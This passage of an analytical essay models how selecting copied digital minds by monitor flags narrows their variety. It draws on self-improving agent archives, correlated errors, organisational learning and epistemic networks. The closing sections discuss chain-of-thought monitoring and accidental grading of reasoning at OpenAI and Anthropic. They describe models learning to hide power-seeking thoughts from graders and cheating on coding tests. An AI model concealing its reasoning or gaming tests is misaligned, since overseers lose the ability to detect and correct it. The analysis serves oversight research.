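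The resulting mixture isn't necessarily the most productive one. *Frequency-dependent selection* (Charlebois and Balázsi, 2016) makes this point about microbes, and it also holds for the first formula. With *a* at 2%, the company's output would be highest with equal numbers of curious and cautious workers, at 0.5% above that of an all-cautious workforce. The flags hold the curious share at 23%, where the gain is about 0.36%. Without flags, the gain would eventually disappear, because the curious lineage would keep some lead at every share below 100% and would spread until it made up the whole workforce.

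A type can also benefit from being rare and still decline. *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli* reports competitions between types of bacteria that had diverged in cultures with several nutrients. The type that formed small colonies did better when rare than when common in nine of the eleven cultures, but it gained ground when rare and lost ground when common in only three.

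The reason a rare type does well also matters. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* distinguishes cases that involve a trade-off between costs and benefits from cases in which rarity is the only advantage, as when predators learn to look for the common kind of prey. If customers simply liked novelty, any unusual lineage would benefit, curious or not. Curiosity would be more secure if it made workers better at something the cautious lineage did badly. Nobody seems to have measured how the value of a digital mind depends on how many similar minds there are, so every value of *a* here is a guess.

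### Do developers do better by copying only the best?

Developers of AI agents already have to decide which versions to build on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, compared several rules for doing so. Their agent was a program that used a language model to solve coding problems, and it could edit its own code but not the language model. Each run started from one agent and lasted 80 rounds. In each round, the system picked a parent, the parent wrote a modified version of itself, and the system tested this child on coding problems. A child that could still edit code joined an archive, and any archived agent with less than a perfect score could become a parent later.

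An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to s/(1 + n), where s rises with its test score and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half of the problems and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12. The researchers had in effect built in a form of negative frequency dependence, since an agent's chances fall as it has more children.

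The starting agent solved 20% of the problems in one collection, SWE-bench, and 14% in another, Polyglot. The best agents after 80 rounds scored as follows:

| Rule for picking a parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive, favouring high scores and few children | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the current best | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

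Building on the latest version keeps a new version even if it is worse than its parent, so it isn't much like copying by success. Always picking the current best is closer to what the chemical company does. That rule roughly doubled both scores but still fell well short of the archive. Two versions in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a developer who insisted on improvement at every step would have abandoned that lineage.

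Luck may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%. On Polyglot, the gap between keeping an archive and always picking the best is four problems out of 50. The archive run on SWE-bench also cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the run that built on the latest version.

Later work gives the archive some support. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the method to tasks such as reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, and reported little or no progress without the archive. *RSI-Opt* (2026), which describes agents that improve the training of other models, uses a similar rule that keeps children that score below their parents. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that simple search methods often do about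 as well as elaborate ones. In agent design, test scores varied so much that every automated search picked designs that did worse than a simple majority vote.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes a large test of the same problem. Researchers tried 100 candidate skills for an AI agent on ten tasks, 16 times each, and neither test runs nor AI judges could reliably separate the helpful skills from the harmful ones. So a company might miss the small productivity lead that would offset a curious worker's flags.

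An agent's own score is also a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's score in finished archives with that of its best later descendant. For two earlier methods that choose parents by their own scores, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44. The researchers proposed judging an agent by the tests that its whole lineage had passed and failed. They tested this estimate without the branch containing the best descendant, so that it couldn't include the result it was meant to predict, and the correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.63.

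These figures give more weight to agents that had taken more tests. Without the weighting, the new method barely leads on SWE-bench, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 for the better of the older methods. The final agents also differed less than the correlations might suggest. The new method's agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench problems and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, though the new method needed less than half the computing time.

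Judging a parent by its descendants can also go wrong. *Organon* (2026) describes a task in which an AI agent running a search rated each lineage by the better of its own score and its best child's. This kept a parent with a score of 1.13 ahead of a candidate with 2.85, and led to the two worst results in the batch. The agent then cut the weight of this measure to 5%.

These experiments suggest that if the chemical company copies the versions that did best last quarter, it could discard others whose descendants would have been excellent. A version that tries odd hypotheses might be one of those discarded, though none of the experiments measured curiosity. This would matter only if the copies changed through editing or experience.

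The experiments also preserved variety in an archive rather than in a workforce. After a search, the developer can pick the best agent and run a million copies of it. The company might likewise store hundreds of unusual versions while every chemist at work descended from a single one. Hanson similarly predicted that employers would want variety among trainees and consistency among workers.

Flags could weaken even the archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would partly offset a mild penalty, because a flagged agent would have fewer children, which would raise its chance of being chosen as a parent later. But if flagged agents were excluded from the archive, they could not become parents at all, however useful their descendants might have been. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a method that ranks possible parents mainly by performance, with a mild bonus for being unlike their closest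 neighbours in the archive. A developer could use such a bonus to protect unusual agents, unless the monitor flagged them for the same unusual features.

### Other sources of variety

Some variety might appear even if no one tried to preserve it, because some cautious workers may become curious through experience. The value of rarity could add to this effect. Suppose a is 1%, which is too low by itself to keep the curious lineage from dying out, and one in every 1,000 copies of cautious workers turns curious. The curious share then settles at about 15%, compared with less than 7% if rarity brought no advantage. As before, this requires the company to copy experienced workers.

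Specialised jobs could preserve more unusual minds. Suppose 10% of the company's posts are in research, where curious workers are 5% more productive than cautious ones, and the two lineages do equally well everywhere else. If managers order copies separately for each kind of post, curious workers will eventually fill the research posts and cautious ones the rest. If the company instead assigns workers at random and compares the lineages' average output, the curious lineage will lead by only 0.5%, and the flags will eliminate that lead. Whether both lineages survive could therefore depend on whether the company compares them by job or by overall average.

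This kind of coexistence doesn't require anyone to value rarity. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* notes that different types can also persist when conditions vary between places or over time, because a trait that helps in one setting may do harm in another. But the company's workers would still be uniform within each job. A research department staffed entirely by one curious lineage might have nobody who thought differently enough to challenge it.

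Deliberate editing can also produce unusual minds. Every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive descended from a single program, so all the differences between them came from edits. Many edits did damage, and only about 51% of the new agents could still edit code. The edits changed the agents' tools and working methods, but the language model that did the reasoning stayed the same. A company with only cautious workers might be able to make a curious one by editing, but it would have to want one enough to accept many failures. Its overseer might also flag the edited worker as soon as the worker began to think differently.

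Agents can also learn from other lineages. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) improved an agent that had failed at a task by showing it how an agent from another lineage had approached the same task. Comparing the two attempts helps narrow down what went wrong. In the paper's mathematical model, a reliable comparison makes a successful repair more likely than studying the failure alone does. If the chemical company used this method, it would have a reason to keep at least a few curious workers, since a cautious worker can learn little by comparing itself with a near-copy.

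Finally, different countries or companies might flag different things. The two guardrails from Meta and Alibaba agreed only weakly about which sentences were unsafe, which suggests that this could easily happen. A lineage that declined in one country might then do well in another, and trade could bring it back. If the chemical company filled 0.5% of its posts each generation with curious workers from abroad, the curious share would settle at about a third. But this requires the foreign overseer to be more tolerant of curiosity. The curious lineage would have nowhere to recover if governments agreed on a common standard or most companies bought the same monitor.

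### Who benefits from an original mind?

A buyer will pay no more for originality than they expect to earn from it. When a curious chemist discovers that a textbook mechanism is wrong, the employer may profit, but the discovery will also help competitors who read about it, their customers, and chemists who build on it later, none of whom paid for the chemist's work.

Economists have tried to measure this gap for human innovation. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in US non-farm businesses captured only about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations since the Second World War. ITIF (2020), from a Washington think tank, describes a study in which each dollar invested in innovation returned between $4 and $20 in benefits to society. An investor who only broke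 even would have captured 5% to 25% of those benefits.

Suppose the buyer of a copy captures a fraction k of the extra value that a curious worker creates. At the milder flag rates, the buyer would break even if that extra value were 1.53%/k of a cautious worker's output. This is about 6% if k is 25%, 31% if k is 5%, and 70% if k is 2.2%. These values of k come from innovation in general and may not apply to hiring a digital chemist, whose ordinary work would mostly benefit the employer. The calculation applies them only to the extra value from curiosity.

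The same correction changes the results for rare minds. If *a* is 5%, the curious lineage settles at 69% of the workforce when the buyer captures all of *a*, and at about 39% when the buyer captures half. If the buyer captures less than about 31%, the lineage dies out, even though society would have gained from keeping it.

The method in *Mendel Gödel Machine* shows how this could happen among copied minds. When an agent from one lineage improves by studying an agent from another, the system adds the improved version to the first agent's lineage and gives the studied agent no credit. If the chemical company counted output the same way, its curious workers could lose copies because they had made the cautious ones more productive.

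The burden of a flag, on the other hand, falls entirely on the buyer, who loses a worker or waits for a review, and may have to pay for a replacement. This is justified when the flag is correct, because a mind planning to make a poison endangers people who have no say in whether to copy it, and the burden makes the buyer take that danger into account. But a mistaken flag burdens the buyer just as much without protecting anyone.

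The gap would be smaller for a very large employer. A company that employed most of the world's chemists would keep much more of the gain from a new idea in chemistry than a small firm would, so it would have more reason to tolerate curious workers being flagged. But it would probably also use one monitor for all its workers, whereas a thousand small firms might use several different ones.

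## What would a uniform population lose, and what might it gain?

A population of nearly identical minds would tend to make the same mistakes, and few of them would be likely to notice. But it would be easier to test, and less likely to contain one type of mind that does something terrible. Whether uniformity makes a population safer therefore depends largely on which is worse, a disaster that any single type could cause or the failure of every mind at once. Even if uniform minds worked perfectly well, it would still be unclear whether selection wrongs the contented conformists it produces, and whether anyone would be left to correct their founders' mistakes.

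### Why a million copies may judge like one mind

Suppose the chemical company asks N workers to estimate the temperature at which a compound becomes unstable, and averages their answers. Each answer has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two workers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the average of 100 answers is typically a tenth as far from the truth as a single answer. If ρ is higher, adding workers can't reduce the variance below ρσ², because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

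Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent minds that would judge equally well. When ρ is 0.9, a million copies judge about as well as 1.1 independent minds. If one worker is typically off by 10 degrees, the average of all million is still typically off by about 9.5 degrees. A million workers would judge about as well as two independent minds if ρ were 0.5, and as well as ten if it were 0.1.

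Nobody seems to have measured ρ for copied minds. Exact copies with the same information and no randomness in their thinking would always give the same answer, but copies that had spent years on different projects might agree much less. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites work by Schoenegger and colleagues in which groups of existing language models showed the "wisdom of crowds" seen in human forecasting, so the models' errors can't have been perfectly correlated.

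Suppose ρ is 0.9 for two workers from the same lineage and 0.3 for a curious worker and a cautious one. A large workforce divided evenly between the lineages is worth about 1.7 independent minds. If the curious share falls to 18%, the workforce is worth about 1.4, and with no curious workers it is worth 1.1. The company could avoid most of this loss by averaging each lineage's answers separately and giving the two results equal weight. The figure would then be 1.6 even if only one curious worker remained. But that worker, whose thoughts the company's monitor distrusts, would count as much as all the others combined.

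Shared errors do more damage when workers check one another. If three reviewers each miss one dangerous flaw in ten, all three will miss one in a thousand when their errors are independent, but one in ten when they always miss the same flaws.

### What an organisation loses when everyone agrees quickly

Minds can also become alike by learning from the same source. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) simulated an organisation with 50 members and an official code of beliefs. Reality in the model consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Members start with random beliefs about these facts, and the code starts with none. In every period, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability, which March calls the socialisation rate. The code moves toward the majority view among the members whose beliefs match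 reality on more facts than the code's do.

Eventually everyone agrees with the code, whether or not it is right. March found that slower socialisation led to more accurate beliefs in the end, especially when the code learned quickly. The code can learn only from members who disagree with it, so it learns nothing from those who adopt its beliefs at once.

A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a population in which everyone learned at the mixture's average speed. Before the organisation settled, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement and the fast learners got most of the benefit. March points out that individuals would therefore have little reason to learn slowly. Curious workers have the same problem if the company ignores what others learn from them.

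These simulated members change their beliefs, so this part of the model isn't about selection. The part about staff turnover is closer to copying. March replaced some members each period with recruits who had random beliefs. When socialisation was fast, moderate turnover improved the code, even though the average recruit knew less than the person who had left. Recruits helped because a few of their differences were improvements.

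Turnover mattered even more when reality could change. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy first rose, then fell until it was no better than chance, because everyone had come to agree and their beliefs no longer changed with the facts. With 10% turnover, the code stayed moderately accurate. March adds that recruits whose beliefs were already close to the code would be much less useful. The chemical company would be choosing such recruits if it replaced its departing workers with copies of the cautious version.

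Learning is harder in the model than in real life in one respect, because neither the members nor the organisation ever observe reality directly. A real chemist can run an experiment and find that the manual is wrong. Learning is easier in another respect, because the organisation can tell which members are better informed than its code. The company might find this difficult, particularly if its best-informed workers were also the ones with the most flags.

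### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made the stronger claim that choosing the best individuals can produce a worse team than choosing at random. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward by one of them whenever this led to a higher value. It stopped when none of its steps helped. In a team, the next agent continued from that point, and the search ended when no member could reach a higher value.

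In 50 trials with step sizes of up to 12, teams of the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.56, while teams of ten random agents reached 94.53. Hong and Page attribute this to the best agents being less varied. When they compared two agents' step sizes position by position, an average of about 71% differed among the best agents and 91% among the random ones. With teams of 20, the random teams' lead shrank from about two points to about one.

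Choosing teams at random sacrificed very little individual ability. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The chemical company wouldn't want to choose at random if its worst candidates were dangerously incompetent.

Hong and Page also stated a theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson gives a counterexample to the original version and argues that the corrected one is trivial. The theorem assumes that every agent sometimes fails to find the best solution, that whenever one agent gets stuck short of it another can improve on the result, and that several copies of an agent together do no better than one. Under these assumptions, a team that includes every kind of agent will obviously beat a team made only of copies of the best.

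Thompson illustrates the proof with six agents, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times gives a team that almost certainly includes all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 agents almost certainly gives 50 copies of the best one. She thinks this makes the theorem useless for hiring people, since an employer would first have to make many clones of the applicants.

The chemical company can do that, so her objection to applying the theorem to human employees is much weaker for copied minds. Under the theorem, filling 50 posts with the top-rated version is a mistake. The theorem's other assumptions are still doubtful, because fifty digital chemists could divide up a search instead of all repeating it, and some problems may be too hard for every version the company owns.

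She also built teams whose step sizes differed as much as possible, and they did worse than the typical random team. So either diversity wasn't what helped the random teams, or counting mismatched step sizes is a poor way to measure diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

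A more modest claim still holds despite the criticism, that a team fails only on problems that all its members fail on. Suppose the curious and cautious versions each fail on 20% of problems. If their failures are unrelated, a team with one of each fails on only 4%, while 2,000 cautious workers who all think alike still fail on 20%. Most of the gain comes from adding a second way of thinking, but there is no gain if both versions fail on the same problems.

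### When researchers give up too early

Uniform opinion can also stop a group from collecting the evidence that would change it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment that seems better, so only the last two test the new one. Even if the new treatment really is better, there is a 16% chance in this example that both get slightly discouraging results.

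If all four share their results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all then prefer the old treatment. Further work on it reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover the mistake. If D hadn't heard about C's result, D's estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and D would have continued testing the new treatment.

Selection could cause the same failure without any bad luck. If all four researchers were copies of B, who starts at 49%, they would never test the new treatment, whereas four copies of D would all test it. At least for this problem, uniform enthusiasts would be better than uniform sceptics, so the harm depends on what the minds agree about as well as how much they agree.

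Research on stomach ulcers may have gone this way. As the story is usually told, doctors once took seriously the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Then a 1954 study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, apparently because it used the wrong stain. Most researchers focused on stomach acid instead. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with success, but he couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established that bacteria were the main cause, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

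Zollman tested the idea more generally by simulating groups of up to about ten researchers. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed sooner, but were more likely to settle on the worse treatment. When researchers saw only their neighbours' results, a run of unlucky results misled fewer of them, and somebody usually kept testing the better treatment long enough to show that it was better.

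The effect is fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports the results of repeating the simulations with many other settings. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of seeing fewer results fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. It was also smaller in larger groups. Groups of 100 researchers who shared everything were right 99.12% of the time after an average of 20 rounds, while those who saw only their neighbours' results were right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

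So limited communication helps mainly when a group is small, has little data and must choose between nearly equal options. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other remedies, such as requiring more evidence before rejecting a theory, or including some researchers who are stubborn or keep testing theories that look unpromising. To use that last remedy, a chemical company would need the kind of worker its monitor flags.

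Experiments with people have also had mixed results. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* describes one by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups did better even on complicated problems, perhaps because participants copied their neighbours only partially. A theoretical paper, *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026), finds that either very sparse or very dense networks can be best. Sparse networks keep people responsive to their private information, but dense ones do better when it matters more that people can overturn an earlier judgement.

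The need for some disagreement at the start is a more robust result, which Rosenstock and colleagues say holds in all the models they discuss. But disagreement is useful only for a while. Zollman (2009) says in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs can preserve it for long enough, but when researchers have both, they never agree and the group fails to learn the truth. A good research group therefore comes to agree once the evidence is in. Selection by flags makes a population more uniform whether or not the evidence is in. It may also remove the habit of doubting, which the group would need for its next question.

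### What uniformity makes easier

One set of tests can cover every copy of a version. To be 95% confident that a version fails less than once in 1,000 tries, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. With 1,000 different versions, it would need three million. If the company found a fault in one worker, it would know where to look in all the others, and one repair might fix them all. These benefits last only while the copies stay close to the version the company tested.

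A uniform population would also cooperate more easily. Shulman expected shared loyalties to help copies coordinate, and Hong and Page acknowledge that in human groups with diverse identities, there is often more conflict and members trust each other less. *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (Zollman, 2010) models people who conform to those around them and finds that conforming makes their judgements more reliable in some contexts.

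Uniform methods may also reduce the number of extreme results, both good and bad. March notes that standard procedures and shared knowledge often make performance more reliable, which helps an organisation avoid coming last but may reduce its chance of coming first among many competitors. Suppose a standardised workforce has an average result 0.25 standard deviations higher than a varied one, and a spread a fifth smaller. A breakthrough three standard deviations above the varied workforce's average becomes about a fifth as likely, while a disaster three standard deviations below it becomes about 55 times less likely. Someone running a nuclear plant should welcome that exchange, but a drug company looking for one great discovery might not.

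The best argument for having few types is that each additional one might cause a catastrophe. If a thousand independent types each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With a single type the chance is 0.1%, but if that type fails, all its copies fail together.

The next table compares this risk with the quality of the population's average judgement. The figures are for a very large population divided equally among the types, with the same correlations as before (0.9 within a type and 0.3 between types).

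| Number of types | Number of independent minds that would judge as well | Chance that at least one type fails | Chance that every type fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.0% | effectively zero |
| 100 | 3.3 | 9.5% | effectively zero |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 63% | effectively zero |

Ten types provide most of the improvement in judgement, with a 1% chance that at least one fails. Going from ten types to a thousand improves judgement only slightly and makes at least one failure more likely than not. This favours a handful of well-tested lineages over either extreme, but the result depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.3 between different types' errors. If their errors were unrelated, judgement would keep improving as the company added more types.

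The average share of minds that fail is 0.1% in every row. If each failing mind does the same fixed amount of damage, the number of types doesn't change the damage the company should expect. Fewer types are safer if one failing type could cause a disaster on its own, for instance by releasing a deadly virus. More types are safer if the others can stop the one that fails or repair the damage. For example, if digital chemists fail and release a virus, digital doctors of another type are less likely to have failed too, and could treat the victims.

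Different types may also fail for the same reason, especially if they learned from the same data. If half of each type's 0.1% risk came from a shared cause, the chance of at least one failure among a thousand types would drop from 63% to 39%. But the chance of every mind failing together would still be 0.05%, half the chance with a single type. A company could therefore pay to test a thousand types and get little protection from the variety.

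Flags are still not a good way to choose which few types to keep. The case for uniformity depends on the surviving type being safe, which someone would have to establish by testing it. If most flags are false alarms, as in the example with one dangerous thought in 100,000, a lineage can take over because its harmless thoughts look ordinary, even if it is just as dangerous as the lineage it replaced.

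### Have contented conformists been wronged?

Suppose the cautious workers are conscious, enjoy their work and would choose it again. Nobody altered or threatened them. It is hard to see what any of them could complain about. None of them could have been curious instead, because a copy of the curious version would have been a different worker. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If someone has a good life and would not have existed without a certain decision, it seems odd to say that the decision wronged them.

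Some philosophers think contentment isn't enough. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that anyone who creates AI systems with moral status like ours should give them a proper sense of their own worth and the freedom to arrive at values their creators don't share. Adam Bales argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

These arguments are about design, and the chemical company only decided how many copies to make. That difference would matter if the company didn't know its rule's effect. But if it keeps counting flags after learning that this fills its workforce with conformists, it will find it much harder to claim that it never chose what its workers would be like.

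A worker can conform without being servile, though. A cautious worker may accept the textbook because it has read it and found it convincing. If it would change its mind when given a good reason, and could leave a job it disliked, it would have much of the freedom that Schwitzgebel and Garza ask for. Their objection applies more clearly to a worker that can't seriously consider any criticism of the company.

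The curious workers may have a better complaint. If the company deletes them to make room for cautious ones, each loses whatever life it would have had, often because of a mistaken flag. If the company only stops making more of them, the existing curious workers lose nothing unless they care about having successors, as some people care about having children.

The company also can't settle the question by asking its workers whether they are content. Suppose half of the curious workers and none of the cautious ones would object to how the company treats them. At the start, 25% of the workforce objects. After 100 generations at the milder flag rates, 9% does, and after 500 hardly anyone does, although nobody's treatment has improved. Someone who wanted an unbiased answer would have to ask a population the company hadn't selected, perhaps by restoring old saved versions.

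### Mistakes that nobody is left to correct

Suppose the company's founders put a mistake in the manual. Each curious worker has a one in 100,000 chance of noticing it each quarter, and cautious workers never notice it. If half of the 2,000 workers stayed curious, someone would notice after about 25 years on average.

With flag rates of 2% and 0.5%, however, the curious lineage dwindles. Its workers do only about 92,000 quarters of work in total, so there is a 40% chance that none of them ever notices the mistake. With the million-thought record, which gave flag rates of 63% and 9.5%, they do about 2,100 quarters of work, and the mistake has about a 98% chance of lasting forever. Even a worker who noticed it would have to persuade the others, and might be flagged for thinking about it.

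Competition will probably expose a mistake in a chemistry manual, but it might not expose a mistake in a whole society's values if that society has no competitors. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers how a government that controls nearly every part of life might last. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, and after Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to relatively normal lives. In a passage on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or have only been unlucky so far.

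Caplan thinks the survival of totalitarian regimes depends mainly on succession. The next leader has to believe in the system as much as the last one did, and this is difficult while freer countries exist, because potential successors can see how much better life is elsewhere. A world government wouldn't have that problem. According to Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, and admitted that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a figure below 1%, from a calculation it calls highly simplified.

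80,000 Hours lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways totalitarian states have ended. Copied minds could remove two of these. A regime could restore the same loyal officials from saved versions for centuries, so it would hardly need successors. If it also made fewer copies of minds with rebellious thoughts, the share of minds inclined to resist would shrink, although some might only be hiding their opinions. War would still be a threat as long as the regime had rivals.

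Caplan warns that people who want a world government to protect them from global catastrophes could be helping to bring about something worse. The warning applies to thought oversight, because the main attraction of a worldwide overseer is that it could prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. If one country refused to inspect its digital minds, a weapon that killed people everywhere could escape from it. But that country might also be the only place where a lineage that disagreed with the overseer could survive.

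Extreme uniformity might eventually weaken such a regime. In March's model, an organisation whose members all agree does worse and worse as the world changes. The regime would probably lose to any rivals it had, but without rivals it could go on being wrong for a very long time. It might still have the files of its curious lineages, but by then every official with access to them might be a copy of a version that saw no reason to run them.

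## Could thoughts be overseen without selecting on them?

If the chemical company ignored flags when it ordered copies, it could keep reading its workers' thoughts and step in when it found something dangerous, without selecting on those thoughts. AI developers try to do something similar in training, but they haven't always succeeded. Other rules would let flags count but limit how much they narrow the population. Under all of these rules, the company could copy some dangerous minds that a stricter rule would exclude.

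### Keeping the reasoning from the graders

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another AI model, scores a model's attempts at a task. If the grader can see the model's reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. The developer would then lose a source of evidence that Korbak and colleagues already consider fragile.

Developers therefore want to read the reasoning without rewarding or punishing it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for training its most advanced models. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of going ahead.) One guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's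 step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The chemical company could do the same by splitting the work between two departments. The safety department would read thoughts and could stop a worker that was about to make a poison. The copying department would see only finished projects.

This is risky if a version really is dangerous. Suppose one saved version often plans poisonings but is also an excellent chemist. The safety department tries to stop each poisoning attempt, while the copying department keeps ordering more copies. If each copy makes one attempt a year and 1% of attempts get past the safety department, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 10% with ten copies and 63% with a hundred. So the company would need an exception that let the safety department stop all copying of a version once it had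 confirmed the danger.

### When OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its graders could see the reasoning of models in training. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research read an early draft of the disclosure and published an assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had built a system to detect when graders could see a model's reasoning, and found the mistake when it ran the system on past training. For the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the recorded attempts.

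OpenAI then checked for damage, starting with whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. OpenAI also measured monitorability, which is how well a monitor can work out particular facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can read. Monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on monitorability there either, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

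In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning to see how much pressure it took to change the reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected attempts than any released model had, and the pressure didn't change the properties of the reasoning that the researchers measured.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer said the evidence had removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. But he pointed out that the tests could miss a small effect on something rare. In his example, a model mentions that it wants power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. The model learns to stop mentioning it, but the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stay the same.

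Those attempts would be 0.0015% of the total. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Even such a small fraction could matter because OpenAI's training runs are enormous, and the reviewer guessed that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, that would be about 1.5 billion tokens of training under pressure, which may be more than in almost any published research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. He thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to hide misaligned goals or something similarly worrying.

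Much of this depends on trusting OpenAI. The company told Redwood Research that it thought the power-seeking example was unlikely, but couldn't share its reasons. The reviewer wrote that the post wouldn't convince someone who suspected the company of reporting only favourable evidence, although OpenAI had added answers to his most important questions.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the system that set its rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models, one of which had already been affected by a separate error of the same kind. Two leading developers couldn't reliably keep reasoning away from their graders when they wanted to, so some flags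 would probably reach the chemical company's copying department too.

### How flags could still affect copying

Even if the separation worked perfectly, people would still accept or reject whole versions of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and from there to the public. The company also evaluates monitorability during training and before release. These checks are sensible, but they mean that what a monitor finds in a model's reasoning can affect whether the model gets copied, even if no grader ever saw the reasoning.

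Decisions about whole versions can have a large effect even if they are rare. Suppose the chemical company keeps a thousand copies of each version and ignores flags in its regular orders, but each flag has a one in 5,000 chance of leading staff to retire the version. The curious version, which gets 20 flags a quarter, has a 67% chance of lasting 100 quarters, while the cautious version, which gets five, has a 90% chance.

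Staff may also repair a version instead of dropping it. In an OpenAI experiment on coding tasks, a monitor that could see a model's reasoning and actions was very good at spotting attempts to cheat on the tests. During training, the model discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly every task, and the staff noticed both. Anyone who changes the tasks or rewards in response to such a discovery is using what was seen to shape later versions. That could make the models more honest, or it could leave only the cheating that the monitor misses. If the company's staff mistook odd hypotheses for plans to poison people, they might retrain the curious version until it stopped forming such hypotheses.

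Flags can reduce a worker's output. OpenAI's guidelines suggest that an urgent alert should be able to pause a training run automatically. If the chemical company paused a flagged worker for a week, the worker would lose about a thirteenth of its work for the quarter. A copying department that knew nothing about flags would see only that the worker had finished fewer projects, and would order fewer copies of it. The company could correct for this by leaving the lost week out of its calculation.

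The next table uses the growth formula to show how much these leaks could matter, assuming that only some flags cause a worker to lose its copies. A week's pause has about the same effect as a leak of 8%.

| Flags that cost a worker its copies | Curious share after 100 generations with flag rates of 2% and 0.5% | Curious share after 100 generations with flag rates of 63% and 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
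| 1% | 49.6% | 37% |
| 10% | 46% | 0.4% |
| All | 18% | effectively zero |

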